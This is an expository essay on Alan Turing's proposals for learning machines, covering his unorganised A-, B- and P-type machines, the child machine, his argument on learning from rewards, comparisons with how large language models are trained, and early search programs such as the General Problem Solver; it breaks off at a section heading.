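# Can machines reach human-like general intelligence? Turing's goal of a machine that learns from experience

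## The goal Turing set and the terms used to discuss it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that could match people at all kinds of intellectual work, including tasks nobody had prepared it for. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954), who had worked out the theory behind the modern computer, set this aim decades before the name existed. From 1947 he argued that a machine could become intelligent by learning, much as a child does, without anyone writing out every answer in advance.

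People who argue about whether machines can reach human-like general intelligence often mean different things by that term. Some ask how well a machine performs, others how many kinds of task it can handle. A psychologist may want to know whether it learns and makes mistakes as a person does, and a philosopher whether it understands the words it produces. A machine could meet one of these standards and fail another, so evidence that settles one dispute may have no bearing on the others.

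### Programs and universal machines

A program is a list of instructions that a machine can carry out without using judgement. When Turing began his work, the word "computer" meant a clerk who did sums by following written rules. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing asked readers to picture such a clerk with a book of rules and an unlimited supply of paper. In a digital computer, a store replaces both the paper and the rule book. An executive unit carries out individual operations, such as adding two numbers, and a control ensures that the instructions are carried out in the right order. An instruction might be to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and leave the result in 4302. In Turing's example, the machine stores this instruction as the ten digits 6809430217.

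Conditional instructions greatly extend what a program can do. One might tell the machine to jump to another part of the list of instructions if a certain position contains 0, and otherwise to carry on. This lets the machine repeat the same few steps until some condition holds. Turing compared such instructions to a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's each morning until her shoes are ready. She can ask him every day, or she can pin up one notice in the hall, which he reads as he leaves and destroys when he comes home with the shoes.

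In 1936 Turing had described a simpler, abstract machine, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares and a scanner that examines one square at a time. The scanner can print a symbol, move one square left or right, and switch between a fixed number of internal states. A table specifies what it does in each state. The table is a program, and each different table defines a different machine. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, gives one of Turing's examples, which needs only four lines. In state *a* the machine prints 0, moves right and goes into state *b*. In *b* it moves right and goes into *c*. In *c* it prints 1, moves right and goes into *d*, and in *d* it moves right and returns to *a*. On a blank tape it prints 0 1 0 1 without end, leaving a blank square after each digit.

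Turing showed that a single universal machine, with one fixed table of its own, can do the work of any other such machine, which makes the others unnecessary. The other machine's table is written on a tape as a string of symbols, and the universal machine reads this description and does whatever the other machine would have done. Turing (1947), in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, explained that "the complexity of the machine to be imitated is concentrated in the tape". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* offers a modern parallel: software on one computer can simulate another computer. A universal machine needs only new instructions to do a new job. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, point out that the earliest large electronic computers, the British Colossus and the American ENIAC, did not store programs in memory, so operators had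 to re-route cables and set switches by hand for each new job.

A universal machine can carry out any procedure that a clerk could follow by rote, given enough time and paper, though not necessarily quickly. Turing proved in the same 1936 paper that some precisely stated mathematical problems cannot be solved by any such procedure.

### From universality to a mind

Turing stated the consequence for minds most plainly in a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951, which Copeland reprints. He argued that a digital computer can replace any rival design of calculating machine, because it can be programmed to work out what the other machine would print and then print the same. If real brains are a sort of machine, a digital computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain. Imitating something more complicated requires a larger store and a longer program, but not a more complicated computer.

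Turing stated his assumptions. The machine to be imitated must be more like a calculator than a bulldozer, and its behaviour must be predictable by calculation, at least in principle. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy makes such prediction impossible for the brain. The computer imitating it must also have enough speed and storage, and Turing thought it would probably need to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester University computer.

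The main issue is predictability. On chance, Turing replied that a machine can include a random element, such as a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, or can simply produce results that look random to anyone who doesn't know how it is built. In his 1950 paper, he addressed the related difficulty that the nervous system varies continuously, whereas a digital computer jumps between distinct states. A small error in the size of a nerve impulse may therefore make a large difference to what follows. Turing answered with the example of the differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine. A digital computer could not predict exactly what figure the analyser would give for π, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find the two machines very hard to tell apart.

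This is a good reply because it means the computer only has to give the right sort of answer, not duplicate a particular brain's next thought. The argument still assumes that computation can approximate whatever the brain does when it thinks, which Turing thought reasonable but did not prove.

The argument also does not show how to find the program. Turing compared the task to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, without enough paper or any idea what to write. Engineers have since solved the first problem, which corresponds to a lack of computer storage. In 1950 Turing said he would be surprised if satisfactory play in his imitation game, a test by typed conversation, needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage. That is about 125 megabytes, a small fraction of what a phone now holds. His proposals about learning address the second, harder problem of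 what the program should contain.

### What Turing wrote between 1947 and 1951

Turing's lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 was mostly about engineering. He spent much of it on memory, and estimated that the machine he was designing would have about the storage capacity of a minnow. Near the end he asked whether people must always use computers for jobs they have thought out in detail. He imagined a machine that could modify its own instructions. After some time the instructions might have changed beyond recognition but still give useful results, and the machine would be like a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added more by independent work.

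Turing then turned to chess. He thought it would probably be easy to write instructions that would beat an average player, but did not consider such a victory very significant. He followed this with the well-known remark, "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience." He added that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides the mechanism, "but this of course does not get us very far". Copeland prints that last clause in the text of the lecture but omits it when quoting the passage in a later introduction. The omission changes the sense a good deal, because the clause shows that Turing knew in 1947 that he did not yet have a method.

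He spent the following year at Cambridge, on leave from the National Physical Laboratory, looking for one. In the resulting 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", he proposed training "unorganised machines", built largely at random, and hypothesised that "intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search". On this view, solving a problem means going through possible solutions, with some guidance about where to look, until one fits. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, called the report a "schoolboy's essay", and Turing never published it. Copeland notes that the American researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon independently proposed the same hypothesis about eight years later, and that it became a central tenet of their field.

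*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* followed in October 1950 in the philosophy journal *Mind*. Its main proposal was to judge machines by how well they do in the imitation game instead of arguing over definitions of thinking. It also introduced the child machine, a simple starting program that would reach adult ability through education.

In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk that Copeland dates to about 1951, Turing connected learning with breadth. He conceded that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests, but it would still be recognizable as a machine because it would keep making the same sort of mistake and be unable to correct itself. A machine that learned could start out comparatively simple and, through suitable experience, come to deal with "a far greater range of contingencies".

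### Human-level, human-like and general

Turing did not use the term "general intelligence", but he came near to it in his 1950 paper, where he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". The phrase describes a level of ability (competing with people) and a breadth of ability (all purely intellectual fields), but not a method for achieving them.

Later writers have often treated human-level, human-like and general intelligence as the same thing. A machine is human-level at a task if it performs as well as people do, by whatever means. It is human-like if it learns, represents the world or makes errors the way people do. General intelligence is competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones.

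The terms for machine intelligence easily shift in meaning, as the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's essay *The Turing Trap* (2022) shows. Brynjolfsson avoids "human-level" because it suggests that intelligence lies on a single scale, perhaps with people at the top, and uses "human-like" instead. He adds that people often treat AGI as a synonym for human-like AI, although a machine that could solve every problem that any human, animal or machine can solve would not be much like a human. He is right to object to a single scale, and a machine's level therefore has to be judged task by task. But he uses "human-like" largely to describe which human tasks a machine can take over, so a program that replaces a translator could count as human-like even if it translates differently.

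Four cases pull the terms apart.

| Case | Human-level? | Human-like? | General? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Far above people at arithmetic, and useless at anything else | No | No |
| Chess program | Above the best players, at one game | No | No |
| Octopus | Below people at most intellectual tasks | Only distantly | To a degree, within its own way of life |
| Person | The standard of comparison, though any one person is poor at many tasks | Yes | Yes |

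Brynjolfsson observes that a 1970s calculator surpasses the most intelligent human at multiplication, and that a chimpanzee does so at short-term memory. Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, said that its chess system played in an "almost alien" way. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer attributed the system's superiority to its not having learned from humans, but it had learned from a very large number of games against itself. A machine can therefore meet Turing's 1947 demand that it learn from experience, and surpass every human player, while remaining specialized.

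The octopus suggests that an animal can have some breadth of ability without being much like a person. It can learn its way through a maze or work out how to open a jar, and most of its neurons are in its arms. Whether that counts as general intelligence depends on how many tasks one requires and how unfamiliar they must be. Many people cannot play chess, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence, because they could learn. Anyone who claims that a machine has reached "human level" should specify which people it is being compared with, and whether it can learn new tasks or only perform those it already knows.

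Turing explicitly accepted that a machine might think in a way unlike people. His 1950 paper raised the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does", and that his game would then put them at an unfair disadvantage. He called the objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could still play the game satisfactorily. Success would therefore count in a machine's favour, but failure would not show that it could not think. Human-likeness entered Turing's programme mainly through his method, which modelled the education of a machine on that of a child, and one can accept his goal while doubting that analogy.

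### How a large language model is made

Much of the current debate is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers cut a huge stock of text, such as books, web pages and computer code, into tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. The network takes in a stretch of this text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares the prediction with the token that did come next and computes a penalty:

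penalty = −ln(probability given to the correct token)

The penalty is about 1.6 for a probability of 0.2 and about 0.2 for a probability of 0.8. The program uses calculus to find which way to shift each weight to reduce the penalty, then shifts them all by a small amount. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns to continue text fluently. It also learns a good deal of grammar and factual knowledge, because these improve its predictions. Developers often train networks on images and sound as well.

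A network at this stage continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers usually train it next on instructions paired with good replies, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In mathematics or coding, the grader may be a program that checks the result. For qualities such as helpfulness, it is often a second model trained on people's judgements. This training has contributed much to models' ability to work through long problems step by step.

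Turing anticipated a puzzle about learning machines. If a machine's rules describe completely how it will react, how can learning change them? He replied that the rules that learning changes are "of a rather less pretentious kind", with only temporary validity, and pointed to the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. Training changes an LLM's weights, while its formula and the training procedure stay fixed. Developers normally freeze the weights too when they release a model. The released model can still use information in the current conversation, which is called in-context learning, but this does not change the weights.

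### Two routes, and the question of interpretation

Turing proposed two ways to make a computer intelligent. The first, announced in 1947, was learning from experience. The second, a hypothesis from 1948, was problem solving by search, which had roots in his war work. Donald Michie, a fellow codebreaker, told Copeland that Turing often spoke during the war of machines that would search through possible solutions, guided by rules of thumb. The bombe, the codebreaking machine Turing designed, searched through settings of the German Enigma cipher machine in much this way. The two proposals are compatible. In 1950 Turing described learning itself as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, which is close to what happens when a grader scores an LLM's attempts.

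Neither proposal settles how a machine's symbols relate to the world. At the end of his 1950 paper, Turing considered two ways to begin. One was to start with a very abstract activity such as chess, and the other was to give the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both. A machine trained only in the first way might solve every problem given to it in symbols without ever having encountered the things those symbols stand for. It is a further question whether such a machine would interpret the world as people do.

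## Turing's learning machines: how a machine was to be taught

Turing's 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", takes the human infant as its model. Turing accepted that the brain has definite circuits for breathing, sneezing and following a moving object with the eyes, but he thought the more intellectual activities were too varied to work this way. He pointed out that English and French speakers differ in the training their brains' language areas have had, not in how their brains developed. He concluded that large parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, have no settled function in a newborn baby and acquire one through upbringing.

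Turing intended his unorganised machines to acquire a purpose through training. He described three designs. The A-type and B-type are networks of simple units that work a little like nerve cells, while the P-type is a Turing machine with gaps in its table of instructions. He left out most of the body for practical reasons. He had no electronic computer to use, so he worked through his examples on paper.

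### A random network: the A-type machine

An A-type machine has N units, each of which is in state 0 or state 1. For every unit the builder picks two sources at random from among the N units (a unit may be its own source) and connects them to it. A clock keeps the whole network in step. At each tick, which Turing called a moment, every unit takes a new state by the same rule, using the states of its sources at the previous moment:

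new state = 1 − (state of first source × state of second source)

A unit therefore goes to 0 only if both its sources were at 1. Engineers call this operation NAND, and a large enough circuit of such units can carry out any logical operation. Turing's example has five units.

| Unit | Sources | Moment 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
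| 2 | 3 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The machine starts in state 11001, reading down the first column. Unit 5's sources are units 2 and 5, which are both at 1, so it goes to 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. Every other unit has at least one source at 0, so it goes to 1. The new state is 11110, and repeating the calculation gives 01101, 00110 and 11101. From 11101 the machine returns to 00110, and it then alternates between those two states.

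A machine with five units must eventually repeat itself, because it has only 2⁵ = 32 possible states and each state determines the next. With 100 units, it could run for up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, moments before repeating, and its behaviour can be very complicated. Turing thought the A-type was about the simplest possible model of a nervous system with randomly arranged neurons. But its wiring never changes, so a teacher has nothing to adjust.

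### Connections that training can set: the B-type machine

To make a B-type machine, Turing replaced every connection in an A-type with a small circuit of three units. Depending on how it starts, this circuit swaps 0 and 1 in every signal, sends out 1 whatever comes in, or alternates between the two from one moment to the next. The second setting in effect cuts the connection, because a unit multiplies its two inputs together and multiplying by 1 makes no difference. With two extra inputs on each circuit, a teacher can choose the setting from outside, cutting some connections and opening others until the remaining network does something useful. Turing drew a small B-type at random and found that, with four of its seven numbered connections cut and the other three open, it passed on a signal after four moments.

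He also claimed that a B-type with enough units and the right settings could do any required job, and could even become a universal machine. He remarked that a formal proof might be of some interest, but did not give one. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, pointed out that the claim is false as it stands. When two signals, *a* and *b*, pass through open connections into a single unit, the connections turn them into 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*. The unit then produces 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is 1 if either signal is 1. If one connection is cut, the unit repeats the other signal, and if both are cut it gives 0. Raising an input from 0 to 1 therefore never lowers the output of a unit, or of any chain of such units. So a B-type cannot detect whether *exactly one* of two signals is 1, because its output would have to fall from 1 to 0 when the second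 signal also becomes 1.

Copeland and Proudfoot repaired the design by putting two of Turing's circuits in a row on every connection, so that the second swap undoes the first. Craig Webster, who had helped write a simulator for them, objects to this in Compucology's *Copeland and Proudfoot miss the mark*. Webster would leave some connections plain, as in an A-type, which needs fewer units. Webster also complains that Copeland and Proudfoot's 1999 *Scientific American* article presented the doubled circuit as Turing's own. The 1948 report supports this complaint, since no setting of Turing's circuit passes a signal on unchanged. Copeland's 2004 introduction describes the original circuit correctly and offers the doubled one as a remedy. Both repairs are easy, and the mistake does not invalidate Turing's idea.

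A more serious difficulty is that Turing had no procedure for finding good settings. A B-type built from 50 original units has 100 adjustable connections, and if each is either open or cut, there are again about 10³⁰ combinations. Compucology's *Unorganized machines and the brain* describes one way to search them by imitating evolution. To get a network that adds two binary digits, Webster starts with a population of random networks and scores each from 0 to 4 by how many of the four possible sums it gets right. Higher scorers leave more offspring, which combine features of both parents, and the cycle repeats until some network scores 4. Turing's report mentions evolutionary search as something that happens in nature, but he did not propose it for training B-types.

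### Pleasure and pain: the P-type machine

Turing's own teaching experiments used the P-type machine. He argued that human children learn largely through rewards and punishments, so it ought to be possible to organise a machine using only two signals from the teacher, "pleasure" and "pain". He added in 1950 that the words did not imply that the machine had feelings.

At each moment a P-type machine is in one of N numbered situations. It performs the action that belongs to that situation and moves to one of two others. From situation *s*, alternative 0 leads to the remainder when 2*s* is divided by N, and alternative 1 to the remainder when 2*s* + 1 is divided by N (a remainder of 0 stands for situation N). In some situations a memory unit picks the alternative, and in others a "sense line" does, through which the teacher can send 0 or 1. In the rest, the machine consults a table that Turing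 called its character. This is the part that training alters, and it works as follows:

- Where the table has an *uncertain* entry, the machine picks 0 or 1 at random, acts on it and records the choice as *tentative*.
- On later visits, it follows the tentative entry.
- Pleasure makes every tentative entry *definite*, and nothing changes it after that.
- Pain turns every tentative entry back into an uncertain one.

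Turing suggested keeping the tentative entries in pencil and the definite ones in ink. His small example has five situations and one memory unit.

| Situation | Action | What picks the alternative | Next if 0 | Next if 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Character table | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | B, and set memory to 1 | Character table | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | B | Character table | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A, and set memory to 0 | Sense line | 3 | 4 |
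| 5 | C | Memory unit | 5 | 1 |

The machine starts in situation 3 with every entry in its character table uncertain. It performs B, draws a 0 and moves to situation 1, where it performs A, draws a 1 and moves back to 3. Both entries are now tentative, so the machine keeps following them, repeating B, A, B, A. When situation 3 comes up for the fourth time, the teacher applies pain, which erases both entries and lets the machine break the cycle. When it next reaches situation 1, it draws a 0 and moves to situation 2, where another 0 takes it to 4. It stays in situation 4 while the sense line is at 1, until the teacher switches the line to 0, which sends the machine to 3. There it draws a 1 and moves to 2.

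This run also shows a weakness of the method. The pain signal cancelled both choices without indicating which was at fault or what would have been better, and the machine then drew new ones at random. It had a one in four chance of drawing 1 in situation 1 and then 0 in situation 3, which would have sent it straight back into the same cycle.

### Teaching a P-type to be a universal machine

Turing's main experiment was far more ambitious. He took a P-type with about a thousand situations and gave it an external memory. Part of this was a ring of 64 squares, which the machine could read and alter one at a time. The 32 even-numbered squares held an address, and the address connected the machine to one digit in a main store of 2³² binary digits (about 537 million bytes). He then organised this machine into a universal one, in four steps:

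1. He applied pain continuously while varying some of the sense lines. Constant pain cancels each tentative entry as soon as the machine makes it, so the machine went on choosing at random.
2. After some thousands of moments, he could tell from the sequence of visible actions which situation the machine was in. By further observation he reconstructed its whole table.
3. He worked out which definite entries would turn that table into the one he wanted.
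4. He let the machine wander from situation to situation, and applied pleasure when it made the right choice and pain when it made a wrong or irrelevant one.

The resulting machine had a single kind of instruction. It took the digits *p* and *q* from two places in the store, put 1 − *pq* in a third place, and looked in a fourth for its next instruction. Each unit of an A-type also computes 1 − *pq*, and this operation is enough for any computation, given enough storage and time.

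Turing nevertheless called the technique "perhaps a little disappointing", because it was not much like the way anyone teaches a child. The teacher had to work out in advance exactly how the machine operated and what the finished result should be. Rewards then served only to copy that result into the machine, one entry at a time. Turing had also hoped to see the machine use old lessons in learning new ones, so that a machine that had learnt to add might use the same addition routine when learning to multiply. He could picture how this would happen but could not experiment on a large enough scale to see it. Proudfoot, in *Child machines*, quotes his later remark that the machine "learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching".

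In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, written about 1951, Turing warned that one could easily arrange a machine's experiences so that they automatically built up a structure planned beforehand. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. To prevent it, he wanted the machine taught by a competent schoolmaster who knew nothing in detail about how it worked, while the mechanic who built it could repair it but not teach it. Turing's own 1948 experiment would have failed this standard. He would not have imposed the rule on early experiments, so the failure does not make the 1948 work dishonest, but it does limit what the work proved. Rewards and punishments can install a universal program that the teacher already has, but Turing did not show that a machine could arrive at one through anything like ordinary lessons.

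The talk also sketches a machine with a better memory than the P-type. It would keep an indexed list of everything said to it or by it, and of every move in its games. When it had to make a choice, it would look up similar occasions, see what it had done and how well that had turned out, and at first follow the majority. The schoolmaster would still have two keys for pleasure and pain, but he would need them less as the machine came to recognise signs of approval or anger. Turing also wanted the machine to have a random element, partly because it would be useful in experiments. If an experimenter secretly fixed ten of the machine's yes-or-no choices, about one untouched machine in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would make the same choices by luck, and it should develop about as well. The experimenter would therefore know roughly how much the help had contributed.

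### The child machine and the cost of doing without it

In his 1950 paper Turing first worked out what it would cost to write an adult mind by hand. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He inclined to the lower figures and supposed that most of the space held visual memories. This is how he arrived at his figure of 10⁹ digits for the imitation game, at any rate against a blind man. By his reckoning that is half the contents of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and it is more than 5,700 times what the Manchester computer could then hold. He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so a team of sixty could do the job in fifty years:

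60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

Turing's estimate allows for no holidays and, as he noted, requires that nothing go into the wastepaper basket. He concluded, "Some more expeditious method seems desirable." The estimate is also optimistic in assuming that the sixty workers know what to write.

Turing's storage figure was too low for the method that engineers later adopted. A neural network with one billion weights, each stored as 16 binary digits, takes up 1.6 × 10¹⁰ digits, and the leading language models are much larger. Turing may still have been right about the smallest program that would work, because nobody knows how large it would have to be.

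Turing proposed starting with a child's mind instead. He wrote that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that one would not call education. A programmer could therefore write only the initial state and leave the rest to teaching. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was little enough mechanism to program easily. He expected teaching the machine to take about as much work as teaching a human child. It is still disputed whether so blank a start would be enough.

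Nobody would get the child machine right the first time, so Turing proposed trying one, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

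Turing thought education mattered at least as much as design. In the 1948 report he imagined a wolf born with a human cortex, and thought the wolf would gain little from the cortex without a community of talking wolves to learn from. He also wrote that it would be unfair to expect a machine "straight from the factory" to compete with a university graduate, who has had twenty years of contact with other people. Some early programmers took up the idea quickly. Proudfoot describes a program by Anthony Oettinger that ran in 1951 on Cambridge University's EDSAC computer and simulated a small child sent out shopping. It learned which shops stocked which goods, so on later trips it could go straight to the right one. The program did learn from experience, but it learned only one kind of fact, which Oettinger had chosen in advance.

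### Why rewards are not enough

Turing had seen for himself how slowly a machine learns from pleasure and pain, and in 1950 he gave a general reason. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Each signal is one or the other, so it carries at most one binary digit.

His example was "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to learn by heart. Suppose a child had to discover the text by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no". The opening line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 27 letters. Even with perfectly chosen questions, picking one letter out of 26 takes about 4.7 yes-or-no answers on average, so a child who knew no English would need about 127 answers for that line alone, and half of them would be blows. An adult mind of 10⁹ digits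 would require a billion signals, which would take nearly 32 years at one a second, day and night.

The argument limits only how much a teacher can convey by reward. The pupil can also learn by observing what happens when it acts. The 32-year figure depends on having a human teacher. A computer that marks the pupil's work automatically, as in a game with fixed rules, might give a million signals a second and reach a billion in 17 minutes. Turing's limit is therefore most severe where only a person can judge whether an answer is good.

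Turing proposed adding "unemotional" channels, through which the teacher could pass on information without rewarding or punishing the machine. The sense lines of the P-type were a simple example, but language would be far better. The teacher would first use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, and could then teach it most other things by telling it. Turing described how this might work in a machine with built-in logic. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records that the teacher said so. It may already hold as well established that everything the teacher says is true. From these it derives the command to do its homework, and it is built so that it then starts, without the long series of punishments that might otherwise have been needed.

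Developers of large language models also rely on reward for only part of the training. In pretraining, the model receives the correct answer, the actual next token, at every step. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6, equivalent to 2.3 bits of information, and pretraining runs to trillions of tokens. Much of this information is trivial, such as which of two synonyms an author chose, but a pass-or-fail mark in reinforcement learning supplies at most one bit for a whole solution, which may be thousands of tokens long. By Turing's argument, it makes sense to use prediction for most of what a model has to learn, and rewards afterwards to improve how it applies what it has learned.

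LLMs are trained in nearly the reverse order, however. Turing's child machine would learn from rewards to obey a language and then learn through that language, whereas an LLM acquires language before anyone rewards it. Pretraining also isn't much like a lesson, because most of the text wasn't written to teach the machine, and the machine cannot ask questions about it. In Turing's terms, pretraining is closer to "other experience" than to education.

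Turing foresaw two consequences of teaching a machine instead of programming it, and both apply well to LLMs. He wrote that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He also expected a taught machine to make mistakes, because nothing it learns is completely certain; if it were, the machine could never unlearn it.

### How far Turing anticipated neural networks

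Copeland and Proudfoot think Turing was probably the first to propose making a computer by wiring up simple artificial neurons at random and then training them. They call this an anticipation of connectionism, the study of computing with artificial neural networks. The Americans Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published a theory of networks of two-state neurons in 1943, drawing on Turing's work of 1936, but they said little about learning beyond showing that a network with fixed connections could mimic its effects. Training a random network to do a chosen job seems to have been Turing's idea. In *Machines and Oracles*, a scathing comment on Copeland and Proudfoot's 1999 article, Turing's biographer Hodges grants that the neural networks were a topic of genuine interest, though he finds the article's discussion of them "not beyond criticism". His scorn is for a separate claim in the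 article, about machines that could solve problems no computer can.

Copeland goes further in his 2004 introduction and says that Turing wrote a blueprint for much of connectionism. That is too strong, partly for reasons that Copeland and Proudfoot gave in 1996. Turing had no algorithm for training his networks, and he seems not to have considered connections of variable strength. Later researchers made progress by adjusting such strengths in small steps, so that a network could gradually approach the right behaviour. A B-type connection is either open or cut, and switching it may change the network's behaviour completely. Turing also put his two main ideas in separate machines. The B-type was a neural network with no general method of teaching, and the P-type had a rule for learning from rewards but was not a neural network. Present systems depend on combining the two.

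Turing's work had no influence on the people who developed the field, because the report was not published until 1968. Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, knew nothing of it when they ran the first computer simulations of neural networks in 1954. They trained networks of up to 128 units, with connections of variable strength, to recognise simple patterns. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, whose perceptron of 1957 made such networks famous, seems not to have heard of Turing's machines either.

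Turing wrote in the report that once electronic computers were available, it should be easy to simulate an unorganised machine on one and to program the teaching policy too. The experimenter could leave both running for a long time, then "break in as a kind of 'inspector of schools'" to see what progress the machine had made. This part of the report comes closest to present practice, in which a program trains a large neural network and people check the results at intervals.

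## Problem solving as a route to general intelligence

In his 1948 report, Turing held that training could give a machine discipline, meaning that it would carry out instructions reliably, but that intelligence also needed initiative. He looked for initiative in the way people solve problems. Problems that call for it often have the form "find a number *n* such that ...", and Turing suggested assuming, until someone found a clear exception, that every problem could take this form. The search for a computer program can take it too, because a program is a string of digits that can be read as a number.

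The crudest method is to test the numbers in order until one solves the problem. Turing pointed out that this works only in the simplest cases, since a useful program would normally correspond to a number between 2 to the power of 1,000 and 2 to the power of a million. Even the smaller number has 302 digits. He preferred to build a system of logic into the machine and let it try one sequence of deductions after another until it proved a theorem that solved the problem. He called this "intellectual search" and expected later research on machine intelligence to be largely about it.

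### How a search grows

Setting up a problem for search means specifying the possible states, the moves that lead from one state to another, a test for recognising the goal, and a rule for choosing what to try next. In chess, a state is a position together with whose turn it is, and checkmate is the goal. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) reduces the statement of a problem to a test that a solution must pass and a generator that produces candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test.

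The difficulty is the number of candidates. With 30 possible moves at each of 10 steps, the number of different lines is

30¹⁰ ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁴

With 30 possible moves at each step, a computer that examined a million lines a second would need almost 19 years to search ten steps ahead and about 560 years to search eleven. A computer a million times faster could search only about four steps further in the same time, because 30⁴ is already 810,000. Selectivity helps far more than faster hardware. If a rule picks out the three most promising moves at each step, a ten-step search has only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lines. Researchers call such a rule of thumb a heuristic. It saves time but can discard the best move.

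Newell and Simon did not measure intelligence by the amount of searching. They noted that chess grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches, whereas some programs of the time examined a million. Their simplest example was the equation AX + B = CX + D. One could try numbers for X until one worked, but a competent pupil subtracts CX and B from both sides and divides by A − C, without trying any wrong steps.

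The founders of the field saw from the start that the number of possible answers was a problem. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer. The group would work from the conjecture that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal's seven topics included language, networks of neurons, abstraction, self-improvement and creativity. Another topic was the size of a calculation. McCarthy and his colleagues remarked that if a machine can test a proposed answer, it can solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order. They called this inefficient and wanted a theory of how much calculation a problem requires. They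 thought the main obstacle was that people did not yet know how to write programs that made full use of the computers of 1955, rather than the computers themselves.

### The General Problem Solver

In 1957, Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw tried to put a widely useful heuristic into a single program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described it the following year. Simon was already telling audiences that "there are now in the world machines that think". To apply GPS to a new area, a user had to supply the states, the moves, and a table showing which moves reduce which differences (University of Texas at Austin, *General Problem Solver (GPS)*). Newell and Simon took many of its mechanisms from transcripts of people thinking aloud while solving problems, so they meant GPS to be human-like as well as general.

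Its heuristic was means-ends analysis. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference and looked for a move that would reduce it. If something prevented that move, removing the obstacle became a new goal, which the program treated in the same way. In *Planning*, Spector quotes Newell and Simon's example of a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school but whose car has a dead battery.

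| Difference | Move that would remove it | What the move requires | Is that in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The son is at home, not at school | Drive him there | A working car | No |
| The car does not work | Have the repair shop fit a battery | A shop that knows about the problem | No |
| The shop does not know | Ring the shop | A telephone | Yes |

The program now has a plan, which it carries out from the bottom of the table up: ring the shop, have the battery fitted, drive to school. If ten moves were possible at every step, a blind search might have to try 1,000 three-move sequences to find this one.

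The method fails when the visible difference between the current state and the goal is a poor guide to the next step. The University of Texas at Austin's *Problems with GPS* gives the example of chess, where knowing that one wants checkmate does not tell one how to open the game. Achieving one goal can also undo another. Spector's slides give a well-known example with three toy blocks. Block C sits on block A, with B beside them on the table, and the program has to get A onto B and B onto C. If it starts with A, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it cannot put B on C without taking A off again. If it starts by putting B on C, A ends up beneath both. The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B, so the program has to interrupt work on one goal to deal with the other. Later planning programs handled this by delaying decisions about the order of steps for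 as long as possible.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

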